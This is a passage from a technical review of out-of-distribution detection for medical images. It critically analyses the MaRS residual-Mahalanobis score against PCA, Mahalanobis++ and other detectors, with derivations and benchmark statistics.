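The lowest-variance components gave the best ranking but the least reliable threshold. Setting the threshold at a percentile of held-out scores, as in MaRS, avoids most of this problem.

Rippel and colleagues already used shrinkage and set its amount, α, with the Ledoit–Wolf formula, which minimizes the expected squared error of the covariance matrix. The formula needs only ID data, so a hospital could use it with MaRS. However, it optimizes the accuracy of the matrix rather than detection, and Doorenbos and colleagues found that shrinkage made little difference to their detector overall.

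A direction can also show little variation because the training data are too narrow. Tonini and colleagues explicitly assume that the training data represent all the variation of normal operation. If every adult film in a hospital's training set comes from one X-ray machine, the directions that reflect the machine will barely vary. Covariance weighting will then give high scores to films from a second machine, even if the hospital regards them as normal.

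### Before or after the final normalization

MaRS does better on embeddings taken before the backbone's final normalization layer, while Mahalanobis++ and the PCA residual do better on embeddings taken after it. This layer is a LayerNorm, which standardizes each embedding separately. Di Salvo and colleagues argue that it flattens the differences in variance between directions and so suppresses the low-variance directions where deviations are most informative.

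This explanation has a problem. Suppose a fixed invertible matrix A transforms every residual. The covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, and the new score is

(Ar)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Ar) = rᵀΣ⁻¹r,

the same as before. A could make all the variances equal without changing the score of any input, so a flatter spectrum can't by itself harm a covariance-weighted score.

LayerNorm is not a single matrix, however. It computes

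LN(z) = g ⊙ (z − z̄)/s + b,

where z̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of that one embedding, g and b are learned constants for each entry, and ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. Its operations differ in what the covariance can undo.

| Operation | Effect on information | Can the covariance compensate? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract z̄ | Removes one direction | No, but only one of 384 is lost |
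| Divide by s | Removes the embedding's overall scale | No, because s differs between inputs |
| Multiply by g and add b | None, if no entry of g is zero | Yes, if the reconstruction changes in the same way |

Dividing by s is the more likely cause. Suppose the autoencoder is linear with no constant terms, so that multiplying an embedding by 1.5 also multiplies its residual by 1.5. Suppose also that familiar inputs average 384 on the weighted score, with a standard deviation of 28. An unfamiliar group that differs only in having embeddings 1.5 times as large then averages 1.5² × 384 = 864, which is easy to detect. Dividing by s removes this difference, so the group's embeddings match the familiar ones exactly.

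Scale can also make detection worse. If the unfamiliar embeddings are 0.75 times the familiar scale, their average score is 216, which makes them look more familiar than the familiar inputs. Dividing by s helps in this case. Guan and colleagues found this kind of difference on ImageNet, where the unfamiliar embeddings were shorter. Variation in scale among familiar inputs also hurts detection. A standard deviation of 10% in scale would raise the standard deviation of the ID scores from 28 to about 80.

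MaRS may therefore do better before LayerNorm because scale carries useful information on these medical datasets. Scale doesn't explain everything, since Müller and Hein's Mahalanobis++ already scales embeddings to unit length, yet also benefits from LayerNorm. This may be because a few very large entries dominate an embedding's length before LayerNorm, and the constants in g reduce their influence.

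The autoencoder also complicates the comparison because it minimizes plain squared error. Changing the size of the entries therefore changes which of them it reconstructs well and, with a fixed learning rate, how fast it learns. Two simple experiments could separate these explanations. Scoring inputs by s alone would show whether scale distinguishes familiar from unfamiliar images. Applying only g and b, without dividing by s, would show how much the autoencoder's training matters.

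One can also partly remove scale, for example by dividing embeddings by ‖z‖^β before training the autoencoder in MaRS. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, report that choosing β from the geometry of the ID data alone typically beats fixed normalization for Mahalanobis distances on whole embeddings.

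## What the autoencoder adds to a projection and a covariance matrix

Most of the evidence for giving more weight to low-variance directions comes from detectors without an autoencoder. Kamoi and Kobayashi, Rippel and colleagues, and Doorenbos and colleagues all computed Mahalanobis distances on whole embeddings. If the covariance matrix accounts for most of the detection performance, it isn't obvious why MaRS needs to train a network first.

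### Splitting the Mahalanobis distance

Suppose PCA takes the autoencoder's place. Write Σ_z for the covariance of the embeddings and Σ_r for the covariance of the residuals, and let uᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of Σ_z. If PCA keeps the first k of the d directions, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean μ splits into two sums:

d² = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (uᵢᵀ(z − μ))² / λᵢ + Σᵢ₌ₖ₊₁ᵈ (uᵢᵀ(z − μ))² / λᵢ.

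The first sum covers the subspace that PCA keeps. The second equals the covariance-weighted score of the PCA residual, because the residual contains the components outside that subspace unchanged, with the same variances λᵢ. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the point (5, 1) has a squared distance of 18/9 + 8/1 = 10. If PCA keeps the rising diagonal, the residual loses the first term, which is 2, and its weighted score is 8.

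Σ_r has rank d − k, so it has no ordinary inverse. The pseudo-inverse is often used instead. It inverts the non-zero eigenvalues and gives the other directions no weight. AWS's *Source code for fortuna.ood_detection.mahalanobis* uses it for distances on embeddings. This is harmless for PCA residuals, since no input has a residual in the missing directions, but risky when the zeros come from a shortage of data. With 300 images and 384 dimensions, at least 85 eigenvalues are zero because the sample has no variance in those directions. The pseudo-inverse then gives no weight to a new input's deviation along them, however large.

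Moghaddam and Pentland (1995), in *Probabilistic Visual Learning for Object Detection*, used such an eigenspace decomposition to estimate the probability density of images. If all the leftover variances equal σ², the second sum reduces to ‖r‖²/σ², so the full distance is a weighted distance inside the subspace plus a multiple of the squared length of r.

Process engineers know the weighted PCA residual as Hawkins's statistic. Qiu and Zhu (2011) concluded in *The applicability of Hawkins statistic for PCA modeling* that near-zero eigenvalues don't make it numerically unusable in industrial monitoring. In their one simulation, the statistic worked about as well as the unweighted residual.

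Two recent detectors use only some of the directions in the embedding space. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) measures a weighted distance inside a 16-dimensional subspace for the predicted class and ignores everything outside it. *ReMaD* (2026) keeps the directions with the most variance, on the grounds that dividing by near-zero eigenvalues magnifies noise. Both choices make the covariance easier to invert, but they discard the directions that MaRS is designed to emphasize.

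A weighted PCA residual is therefore just the full distance with some directions left out, and leaving them out seems to matter little. When Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted one Gaussian to all of CIFAR-10, without labels, the AUROC on house numbers was 93.92% with every direction and 93.94% without the nine noisiest. Dropping the noisiest components lowered performance by only 0.6 points in the industrial tests of Rippel and colleagues, and it helped on a vision transformer that Janiak and colleagues tested.

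### A linear autoencoder that has not finished training

PCA reproduces its k directions exactly. A linear autoencoder trained by gradient descent generally only comes close, and the difference has a surprising effect on the weighted score. Di Salvo and colleagues don't discuss this case, so what follows is a derivation, not a published finding.

Let the reconstruction be ẑ = Az + b. The mean residual is m = (I − A)μ − b, and therefore

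r − m = (I − A)(z − μ) and Σ_r = (I − A) Σ_z (I − A)ᵀ.

If I − A has an inverse, it cancels from the centred score, as any fixed invertible matrix does:

(r − m)ᵀ Σ_r⁻¹ (r − m) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ_z⁻¹ (z − μ).

The right-hand side is the Mahalanobis distance of the embedding, and it doesn't depend on the autoencoder. This result requires only that A doesn't reproduce any direction perfectly, so it holds for any bottleneck width and after any amount of incomplete training.

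The point (30, 30) shows the cancellation. Suppose a linear autoencoder reproduces some share of each embedding's component along the rising diagonal and none of its component along the falling one. The last column adds a small constant, or ridge, of 0.001 to each variance before inverting, as *Don't Replace, Complement* does.

| Share reproduced | Squared length of the residual | Residual variance on familiar data | Weighted score | Weighted score with ridge |
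|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,800 | 9 | 200 | 200 |
| 90% | 18 | 0.09 | 200 | 198 |
| 99% | 0.18 | 0.0009 | 200 | 95 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 (pseudo-inverse) | 0 |

During training, the point's residual shrinks by a factor of 10,000 in squared length, but the residuals of familiar points shrink just as much, so the weighted score stays at 200. Better reconstruction therefore doesn't make the point easier to detect. The score falls to zero, and the point goes undetected, only when reconstruction is perfect. With the ridge, the score instead declines gradually, because the ridge treats very small residuals as noise.

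The same algebra applies to a covariance matrix estimated from data. The sample covariance of the residuals is (I − A) times the sample covariance of the embeddings times (I − A)ᵀ, so the two scores are equal for every input. Estimation errors therefore affect both scores equally, and a linear autoencoder with I − A invertible cannot filter out any of them.

This may be relevant to MaRS, even though its autoencoder is probably nonlinear. Before training, a small network's output hardly depends on its input. With the default starting weights of PyTorch, a common software library, four layers of the sizes used in MaRS pass on at most about a ninth of the variation in an embedding. The residual is therefore roughly the embedding minus a constant, and its weighted score is roughly the embedding's Mahalanobis distance.

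The earlier estimate for the mean residual suggested that 50 epochs on 1,535 skin images could leave the network close to this state if the software averages the loss over the entries. Di Salvo and colleagues write the loss as a sum, which would train the network faster, but they don't give the batch size. Comparing the variance of the residuals with that of the embeddings in each direction would show how much the autoencoder had learned.

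### What nonlinearity could add

The cancellation does not apply to a nonlinear autoencoder, because no single matrix A describes what it reproduces. The two classes used earlier to compare distances, which lie on arcs to the left and right of the origin, are an example. Together they have a mean of (0, 0), a horizontal variance of 19 and a vertical variance of 6.

A new embedding at (0, 0) lies in the empty space between the classes. Its distance from the overall mean is zero, so it scores as perfectly familiar under a single Gaussian. A one-dimensional PCA that keeps the horizontal axis also leaves it with no residual. Suppose an autoencoder maps every input to the nearer class mean, (4.33, 0) or (−4.33, 0). The new embedding's residual then has length 4.33, along a direction where familiar residuals have a variance of 0.222. Its weighted score is therefore 84.5, compared with an average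 of 2 for the training embeddings.

In this ideal case, the weighted residual is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class, obtained without labels. This is the best argument for the autoencoder, and it fits the claim by Di Salvo and colleagues that subtracting the reconstruction removes the variation between classes. But training doesn't guarantee this case. The small autoencoders of Bouman and Heskes reconstructed points in the gap between two clusters almost perfectly, and an autoencoder that did the same here would give (0, 0) no residual.

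Even in the ideal case, the gain may be small. With C classes, the covariance around the class means and the covariance around the overall mean differ by a matrix of rank at most C − 1. The tumour-cell data have two classes, so knowing the classes changes how the score treats only one of the 384 directions. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's CIFAR-10 experiment, with ten classes and 512 directions, the distance to the nearest class and the distance to the overall mean had the same AUROC.

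Neither version was consistently better in their broader tests, which combined several layers and tuned the combination on one OOD set before testing it on others. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the class-based distance reached 98.4% on LSUN scenes, compared with 93.0% for the single Gaussian. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the class-based distance reached only 43.4% on the same scenes, compared with 76.7% for the single Gaussian.

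An autoencoder could also pick up clusters that don't correspond to any diagnosis, such as films from different machines or slides from different staining batches. Finding these clusters might help more than recovering the classes, though nobody seems to have tested this for MaRS.

### Comparisons missing from the MaRS paper

Di Salvo and colleagues tested the autoencoder residual with weighting (MaRS) and without it, but they tested the PCA residual only without weighting. This gap is important because the unweighted PCA residual already averaged 85.0%, ahead of the unweighted autoencoder and only one point behind MaRS. If weighting helped PCA even a quarter as much as it helped the autoencoder, PCA would match MaRS.

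The other missing baseline is a Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean, computed without labels on the same embeddings before their final normalization. By the linear argument, MaRS would compute this distance, apart from the uncentred mean, if its autoencoder were linear and not fully trained. Any advantage MaRS has over this baseline would have to come from nonlinearity, removing directions exactly, or regularization, and the published formula includes no regularization.

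Comparing MaRS with the paper's Mahalanobis++ baseline doesn't show what the autoencoder adds. Besides having no autoencoder, the baseline uses class means, scales embeddings to unit length, and takes them from after the final normalization. Müller and Hein showed that scaling alone can change the result a great deal. The two methods differ by less than one point in average AUROC, and any of these differences could explain that gap.

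It would also be useful to run MaRS with an untrained autoencoder, because good results may not come from training. An earlier version of *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (Sánchez Andreu, 2026) scored bearing vibration signals by the Mahalanobis distance of their embeddings, and credited the good results to a network trained on gravitational-wave detector signals. The audit found that the stored embeddings had lengths of around 10⁻¹², which matches a network with random weights. These embeddings still reached an AUROC of 98.2% in one run, compared with 65.2% for a network trained on ImageNet.

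Sánchez Andreu withdrew the claim about training. The tiny scale didn't matter, because a constant factor cancels out of a Mahalanobis distance just as I − A does. The result shows that covariance weighting can produce a strong detector from untrained features. Random networks did much worse in another run, so the result doesn't show that they are generally good for this purpose.

### Estimating a covariance from 1,535 images

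Regularization matters most for the skin images, the smallest training set in the MaRS experiments. The table extends the earlier Marchenko–Pastur calculation for these 1,535 images to 768 dimensions, again assuming Gaussian data with a true variance of one in every direction. The last two columns give the mean and standard deviation of the weighted score.

| Dimensions | Distinct entries | Range of eigenvalues | Images used for the estimate | New familiar images |
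|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 73,920 | 0.25 to 2.25 | 384 ± 24 | 513 ± 43 |
| 768 | 295,296 | 0.09 to 2.9 | 768 ± 28 | 1,540 ± 111 |

Inverting the covariance matrix turns the underestimated variances into excessive weights. At 768 dimensions, the direction with the smallest estimated variance gets nearly 12 times its proper weight, and the direction with the largest gets about a third of its proper weight. The problem doesn't show up in the images used to estimate the covariance, because those images do vary little along the directions with small estimated variances. New images have a variance of one along those directions, as they do along every other.

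For 384 dimensions, a threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores in the fourth column would be about 423, and roughly 98% of new familiar images would exceed it. Rippel and colleagues had a similar problem. Before they added altered copies of the images to their training sets, a threshold meant to flag 0.3% of flawless products flagged 99.8% of them.

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, tested the method on simulated data. With 2,000 dimensions and two classes of 1,000 examples each, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell to about 50%. A method that compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours stayed above 80%. With 10,000 examples per class, the Mahalanobis distance performed nearly as well.

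The collapse comes from an extreme case with as many dimensions as examples. The skin images have one dimension for every four examples, and at that ratio the separation between familiar and unfamiliar scores shrinks by only 13%, as calculated earlier.

#### Why the autoencoder can make it worse

Residuals have an extra source of error because the autoencoder has usually trained on the same images used to estimate the covariance. Suppose, for example, that PCA is fitted to 1,535 images with 384 equally noisy dimensions, each with variance 1, and keeps the 128 directions that happen to vary most in the sample. The, other 256 directions have an average variance of about 0.70 on the training images and 1 on new ones. A nonlinear autoencoder with about 200,000 weights could understate the variance by more or less, depending on how long it trains.

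The autoencoder reduces its training residuals unevenly, so the weights exaggerate deviations in the directions where it overfits most. If the residuals were understated by 30% in every direction, the ranking would not change.

The most direct remedy is to estimate the covariance from images that the autoencoder hasn't seen. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) does this for Mahalanobis distances on embeddings of brain recordings, using the validation set and a ridge of 0.00001. With little data, though, the held-out set can be too small. A fifth of the 1,535 skin images is only 307, fewer than the 384 dimensions, so the covariance matrix has no inverse.

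Cross-fitting avoids this problem by training five autoencoders, each on a different four-fifths of the images, and collecting residuals from the remaining fifth. Every image then has a held-out residual, but the five autoencoders may differ in what they reproduce, which makes the estimate slightly less accurate.

Shrinkage is another remedy. The Ledoit–Wolf version adapts to the scale of the data, unlike a fixed ridge. On embeddings with values as small as those in the bearing audit, even a ridge of 0.00001 would be much larger than every variance and turn the weighted score into unweighted length. When the training set has many small classes, the classes can also share information, as in the hierarchical models in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, 2026).

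Shrinkage doesn't remove the need for held-out data. Sánchez Andreu used the Ledoit–Wolf estimate and set thresholds to flag 0.1% of the signals used to estimate the covariance. On held-out signals from normal operation, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.05% to 16.6%. Some of that range may reflect real changes in the bearings, but it is far too wide to rely on the nominal 0.1% rate.

### Do residuals filter out high-dimensional noise?

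Di Salvo and colleagues believe that the autoencoder itself reduces this problem. They compared MaRS with Mahalanobis++ on chest X-rays and skin images, using two backbones, a supervised vision transformer and the self-supervised DINOv3, each in a small version with 384-dimensional embeddings and a base version with 768. MaRS did better in almost all of the eight combinations. Because only Mahalanobis++ declined noticeably with the base versions, they suggest that residuals act as an "implicit filter" for high-dimensional variability.

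The experiment is good evidence that the advantage of MaRS doesn't depend on one backbone, but much weaker evidence that the autoencoder acts as a filter. A linear autoencoder that hasn't finished training filters nothing, as the cancellation shows. Removing 128 directions completely would help slightly, reducing the loss of separation on the skin images from 13% to 9% with the small backbones and from 29% to 24% with the base ones. Separation would still decline a lot from small to base, so this can't explain why MaRS held up. A nonlinear autoencoder might do more, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect from those of scaling, normalization and class means.

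The explanation also fits the chest X-rays poorly. The adult films come from a public collection whose standard training split has about 78,000 images, or around a hundred for each of the 768 dimensions. With that many images, estimation error would reduce the separation by only about half a percent. If Mahalanobis++ gets noticeably worse on chest X-rays with a larger backbone, the cause is probably something else, such as how the larger network arranges its embeddings. Janiak and colleagues found that the performance of Mahalanobis detectors varies widely with the backbone and its pretraining.

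A more direct test would need only familiar images. One could divide the average weighted score of held-out images by the average score of the images used to estimate the covariance, once for the whole embeddings and once for the residuals. In the Gaussian calculation above, this ratio is 1.34 at 384 dimensions and 2.0 at 768. If residuals filter out noise, their ratio should stay closer to one as the dimension grows. Repeating the measurement on random subsets of the chest X-rays, from 1,535 films upwards, would separate the effect of sample size from that of the backbone.

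## How the scores compare on shared benchmarks

Di Salvo and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing MaRS and its main competing methods on the same medical images. MaRS had the highest average AUROC, but it beat the next-best method by less than one point.

The comparison uses five pairs of ID and OOD data. Three pairs use MIDOG's tumour cells as ID data and take OOD data from other scanners, from other cancers and species, and from unrelated kinds of cell sample. The fourth pairs adult chest X-rays with children's. The fifth splits one collection of skin images by lesion type. Lesions that don't arise from pigment-producing cells are ID, and those that do, such as moles and melanomas, are OOD. Every score uses embeddings from the same small vision transformer, and the results are averages over three runs with different random seeds. The table gives AUROC except in the last column.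 The one-class SVM draws a boundary around the training embeddings.

| Score | Other scanners | Other cancers | Other cell samples | Children's X-rays | Skin lesions | Average | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 46.7% | 48.9% | 62.7% | 71.6% | 49.0% | 55.8% | 88.0% |
| ODIN | 45.5% | 49.0% | 63.4% | 71.6% | 55.2% | 57.0% | 87.3% |
| ViM | 45.8% | 47.0% | 76.3% | 59.3% | 58.4% | 57.4% | 81.1% |
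| Autoencoder, plain length | 86.5% | 77.8% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% | 81.6% | 50.7% |
| One-class SVM | 87.7% | 81.2% | 99.9% | 91.8% | 49.3% | 82.0% | 48.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.9% | 80.1% | 100.0% | 90.6% | 57.4% | 83.8% | 47.9% |
| PCA, plain length | 92.1% | 82.9% | 100.0% | 92.9% | 57.3% | 85.0% | 45.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 92.6% | 83.8% | 100.0% | 93.1% | 57.2% | 85.3% | 43.6% |
| MaRS | 93.4% | 83.4% | 100.0% | 94.0% | 59.2% | 86.0% | 42.7% |

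The six scores that need no classifier are within 4.5 points of one another, and the three that need one perform much worse. Even MaRS accepts 43% of OOD images on average at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

### How large the lead is

The next table shows how many points MaRS gains over four of the other methods on each pair of datasets. The p-values come from a signed-rank test on the five differences, calculated here from the published averages.

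| MaRS compared with | Other scanners | Other cancers | Other cell samples | Children's X-rays | Skin lesions | Average | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, plain length | +6.95 | +5.63 | +0.11 | +1.27 | +8.34 | +4.5 | 0.03 |
| Nearest neighbours | +2.51 | +3.33 | +0.03 | +3.45 | +1.82 | +2.2 | 0.03 |
| PCA, plain length | +1.34 | +0.51 | −0.02 | +1.10 | +1.99 | +1.0 | 0.06 |
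| Mahalanobis++ | +0.87 | −0.37 | −0.01 | +0.91 | +2.00 | +0.7 | 0.16 |

MaRS beats the same type of autoencoder scored by the unweighted length of its reconstruction error on every pair, and the advantage is large, which is good evidence that weighting improves an autoencoder's score. Its advantage over PCA is much smaller, and it beats Mahalanobis++ on only three of the five pairs.

The signed-rank test ranks the differences by absolute size and adds up the ranks of the losses. The two losses to Mahalanobis++ are the smallest differences, so their ranks add up to 1 + 2 = 3. If the two methods were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Five of the 32 sign patterns give a total of 3 or less, so the probability of a total that low would be 5/32, or about 0.16.

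Di Salvo and colleagues report p < 0.05 for the same comparison. They test 15 pairs of results, one for each of three random seeds on five dataset pairs. Mahalanobis++ involves no randomness, so they compare its single result on each dataset pair with all three MaRS runs. The 15 differences aren't independent, and treating them as independent overstates the evidence. Counting each of the five dataset-pair differences three times would lower the one-sided p-value from 0.16 to about 0.01.

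Repeated runs show whether MaRS would still win on these datasets after retraining, but they provide little evidence about whether it would win on a new dataset. Even counting five pairs overstates the independent evidence for that, because the three MIDOG pairs share their ID images.

The average lead over Mahalanobis++ also depends on how the three kinds of image are weighted. It would rise to 1.0 point if they were weighted equally and fall to 0.35 points if the skin images were left out.

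The choice of embedding could also account for part of such a small lead. MaRS, Mahalanobis++ and PCA each use the embeddings that work best for them, taken either before or after the backbone's final normalization. Di Salvo and colleagues compared the two settings on the same test data and don't describe a separate set of OOD images for making the choice, so all three results may be slightly optimistic.

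### Skin lesions and children's X-rays

Every method is close to chance on skin lesions. This is the pair on which MaRS makes its largest gain over Mahalanobis++, with an AUROC of 59.2%. If ID and OOD scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID lesions would flag about 9% of OOD lesions with MaRS and about 8% with Mahalanobis++.

The task is hard partly because all the images come from one collection, so there is no change of camera or hospital to detect. The ID training set also has only 1,535 images and mixes several kinds of lesion, so its images share few features that a new kind of lesion would lack. Finally, the backbone was never trained to tell skin lesions apart, so it may give ID and OOD images similar embeddings.

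The children's X-rays may instead make detectors look better than they are. The adult and child films come from different collections, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in equipment or image processing. An AUROC of 94% doesn't show that a hospital could detect a child's film taken on its own machine. This affects every score in the table, so it matters less for ranking the detectors than for judging how well any of them would work in practice.

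### Why the confidence scores did so badly

The low results for confidence scores reflect the classifiers in this experiment more than confidence scoring in general. Di Salvo and colleagues trained a single linear layer on the frozen embeddings for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.001, and don't report its accuracy. Gutbrod and colleagues, who created the MIDOG test splits, warn that many detectors need "a highly effective underlying classification model", and they trained a classifier for each of their benchmarks.

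ViM combines the length of a PCA-like residual with the classifier's logits, yet it averages 57.4%, while the PCA residual alone reaches 85.0%. This gap is the clearest sign of a problem, because adding the logits should not lower the average by 28 points if they carry useful information and the two parts are well balanced.

This may be because ViM scales the residual in proportion to the average maximum logit. A linear layer with little training can produce logits close to zero, and the residual then hardly affects the score. The subspace size could also be a cause. ViM usually keeps 512 dimensions for small embeddings, but these embeddings have only 384, so Di Salvo and colleagues must have used a different number, which they don't report.

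The comparison is still relevant to a hospital without a good classifier for its own diagnoses, which would face the same difficulty. It doesn't show how confidence scores would do with a good classifier.

### From medical images to photographs

Most large benchmarks use ordinary photographs, and their rankings may not apply to medicine. Gutbrod and colleagues used 14 medical datasets to test 24 methods that work with an already trained classifier. They concluded that choosing the top methods from photographic benchmarks would probably give poor results on medical images. They tuned the methods' settings on separate validation sets of OOD images, which a hospital with only adult X-rays would not have.

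*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) provides a broader comparison. It describes the medical results of Gutbrod and colleagues as favouring scores computed from embeddings. Its own benchmark compares 22 scores on two kinds of image classifier. The first is VGG-13, a convolutional network (CNN), which analyses an image through small local filters and was trained only on the familiar data. The second is a vision transformer pretrained on a large photo collection and then fine-tuned on the familiar data.

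The in-distribution datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier grouped the OOD datasets into near, mid and far by their distance from the in-distribution images in CLIP's embedding space. For CIFAR-10, the near datasets show other objects, the mid datasets include house numbers and scenes, and the far datasets are Places and Textures.

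#### Reading their metric

One of their two main metrics is AUGRC, the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve. It accepts inputs in order from most to least familiar and tracks the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, then averages this share over every possible cut-off. When testing OOD detection, they count each OOD input as wrong and compare it only with ID inputs that the classifier gets right. If a share π of the inputs is OOD, this gives

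AUGRC = π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + π²/2.

This follows from drawing two inputs at random and using the second's score as the cut-off. The first input adds to the area if it is OOD and looks at least as familiar as the second. If the second is ID, which happens with probability 1 − π, an OOD first input looks at least as familiar with probability 1 − AUROC. If both are OOD, that probability is one half.

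For a given classifier and OOD set, AUGRC ranks scores in the same order as AUROC. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, an AUROC of 90% gives an AUGRC of 0.15, perfect detection gives 0.125, and a difference of 0.001 in AUGRC corresponds to 0.4 points of AUROC. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report AUGRC in thousandths. Their other main metric, AURC, puts more weight on errors among the inputs that look most familiar.

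### Different winners on CNNs and transformers

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use rank tests to find top groups of scores that they can't statistically distinguish from the best. The table lists the scores that appear most consistently in these groups.

| OOD data | CNNs | Fine-tuned vision transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Near | Energy, highest logit, NNGuide | No clear pattern; includes PCA error, ViM, highest logit and Mahalanobis++ |
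| Mid | CTM, fDBD, energy | Kernel PCA error, for three of the four familiar datasets |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | Residual length, ViM, pNML |

CTM is the highest cosine similarity between the input's embedding and any class's weight vector. fDBD measures how far the embedding lies from the boundaries between classes, relative to its distance from the training mean. NNGuide multiplies the energy score by the embedding's similarity to training embeddings that the classifier is confident about. pNML estimates how much a prediction could change if the classifier's last layer were also trained on the new input.

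Reconstruction and residual scores do much better on transformers than on CNNs. One of four such scores was the best in more than half of the transformer comparisons: kernel PCA error in 22%, residual length in 18%, ViM in 11% and PCA error in 5%.

No single score was reliable in every setting. A score's regret is its AUGRC minus that of the best score for the same model and OOD set. On transformers, the lowest average regret for near data was 5.9 thousandths, from a confidence score that measures the expected number of guesses needed to find the true class. Kernel PCA error had the lowest average regret for mid data, at 3.7 thousandths, and ViM had the lowest for far data, at 5.9 thousandths.

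Appearing in a top group is stronger evidence than being left out of one, because the tests don't correct for the large number of comparisons. A stricter version of the tests kept every score in its group but sometimes added others. The choice of metric matters less. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used FPR95 instead of AUGRC, the winner by AUGRC stayed in the top group in 83% of cases.

#### Changing the subspace

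They also computed scores after projecting embeddings onto principal components. For PCA error, fitting a separate subspace to each class and using the one for the predicted class lowered AUGRC by 38.6 thousandths on CNNs and improved all 32 comparisons. On transformers, it lowered AUGRC by 11.6 thousandths and improved 26 of 32. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the gain on CNNs would be about 15 points of AUROC. Using a single subspace for all classes therefore seems to make PCA error much less effective, at least when a classifier can identify the class.

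Projection also improved the Mahalanobis distance on CNNs, in 50 of 64 comparisons. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier kept only the leading components of the whole embedding, which discards the low-variance directions that covariance weighting emphasizes. On these networks, those directions apparently added more noise than information. This is evidence that low-variance directions are not always useful, although it comes from whole embeddings and not from autoencoder residuals.

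### Mahalanobis++ on ImageNet

The ranking changes again when ImageNet is the familiar data. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier ran 21 of the scores on 47 pretrained classifiers and eight OOD sets, for 376 comparisons. Mahalanobis++ was the best score in 34% of them, and the plain Mahalanobis distance was best in 6%. Scaling embeddings to unit length improved the Mahalanobis distance in 83% of comparisons.

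This broadly supports Müller and Hein. Mahalanobis++ was the best score more often than any other, but it can do badly when it isn't the best, and its average regret was 7.2 thousandths, compared with 4.6 for NNGuide. It was the best fixed choice for the vision transformers and for two other modern families, Swin and ConvNeXt, but not for the 16 versions of ResNet-50.

On the smaller datasets, unit-length scaling improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of CNN comparisons and 61% of transformer comparisons, but the scaled version rarely reached a top group. Results for distance scores on ImageNet classifiers therefore may not apply to classifiers trained on smaller datasets.

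Kernel PCA error was best in 0.3% of the ImageNet comparisons, which is surprising given the strong ImageNet results of Fang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose the settings by how well the score separated right from wrong predictions on ID images. Kernel PCA is very sensitive to the kernel's width, and a width that works for that task may not suit OOD detection. Kernel PCA was also the only score whose results were unstable when they changed the sample of training images used to fit it.

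### Frozen backbones with linear classifiers

The experiment closest to a hospital's situation uses two frozen backbones, DINOv2 and CLIP, trained without class labels. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained 40 linear classifiers on the backbones' embeddings across the same four familiar datasets.

On near data, ViM had the lowest average regret of any single score. With DINOv2, ViM and NeCo led together. NeCo measures the share of an embedding's length that lies within the main subspace. As with ClaFR, a larger share means a relatively shorter residual, so NeCo is closely related to a residual score. Some versions of NeCo also multiply this share by the highest logit.

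On far data, Mahalanobis++ had the lowest average regret and was in the top group for three of the four datasets with DINOv2. With CLIP, residual length was in the top group for two datasets.

ViM's success here suggests that using a linear classifier on a frozen backbone does not by itself explain its failure in the MaRS comparison. But the tasks are very different. These backbones were trained on huge collections of photographs, so their embeddings probably separate the CIFAR classes far better than they separate types of cell or lesion.

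### The neural collapse explanation

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier relate changes in which score performs best to neural collapse, a pattern that can develop late in a classifier's training. As it develops, the embeddings of each class gather around their mean, the class means spread out at equal angles, and each class's weight vector lines up with its mean.

They measure the last property by comparing the matrix of weight vectors, W, with the matrix of centred class means, M, after scaling both to length one. The squared distance between them is

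‖W/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖‖² = 2 − 2 cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two matrices when each is treated as one long vector. The CNNs had average values of 0.03 to 0.13, so their cosines were at least 0.93. The fine-tuned transformers had values of 0.85 to 1.27, which correspond to cosines of only 0.37 to 0.57. The linear classifiers on frozen backbones were in a similar range, from 0.61 to 1.29.

Strong collapse should help a score like CTM. If familiar embeddings lie almost exactly along the weight vectors, their cosine similarity to those vectors is close to 1, and an embedding that points in any other direction is easy to detect. When collapse is weak, familiar embeddings are more scattered, so cosine similarity is less reliable.

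The reason weak collapse should favour residuals is less obvious. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that an unfamiliar image's embedding may lie along directions that a transformer learned during pretraining. If embeddings of the familiar classes vary little along those directions, a PCA fitted to them will leave those directions out, and the unfamiliar image will have a large residual. This would explain the results, but nobody has tested it directly here.

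Models with similar collapse measurements tended to have similar rankings of scores, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.63 for the three ways of training the CNNs and 0.70 for the transformers. The measurements also helped to choose detectors for new models. A predictor trained on VGG-13 networks produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each ResNet-18, another CNN. The best score on the shortlist had 55–80% less regret than the best fixed score. This comparison assumes that the user, who still has to choose from the shortlist, picks the best score.

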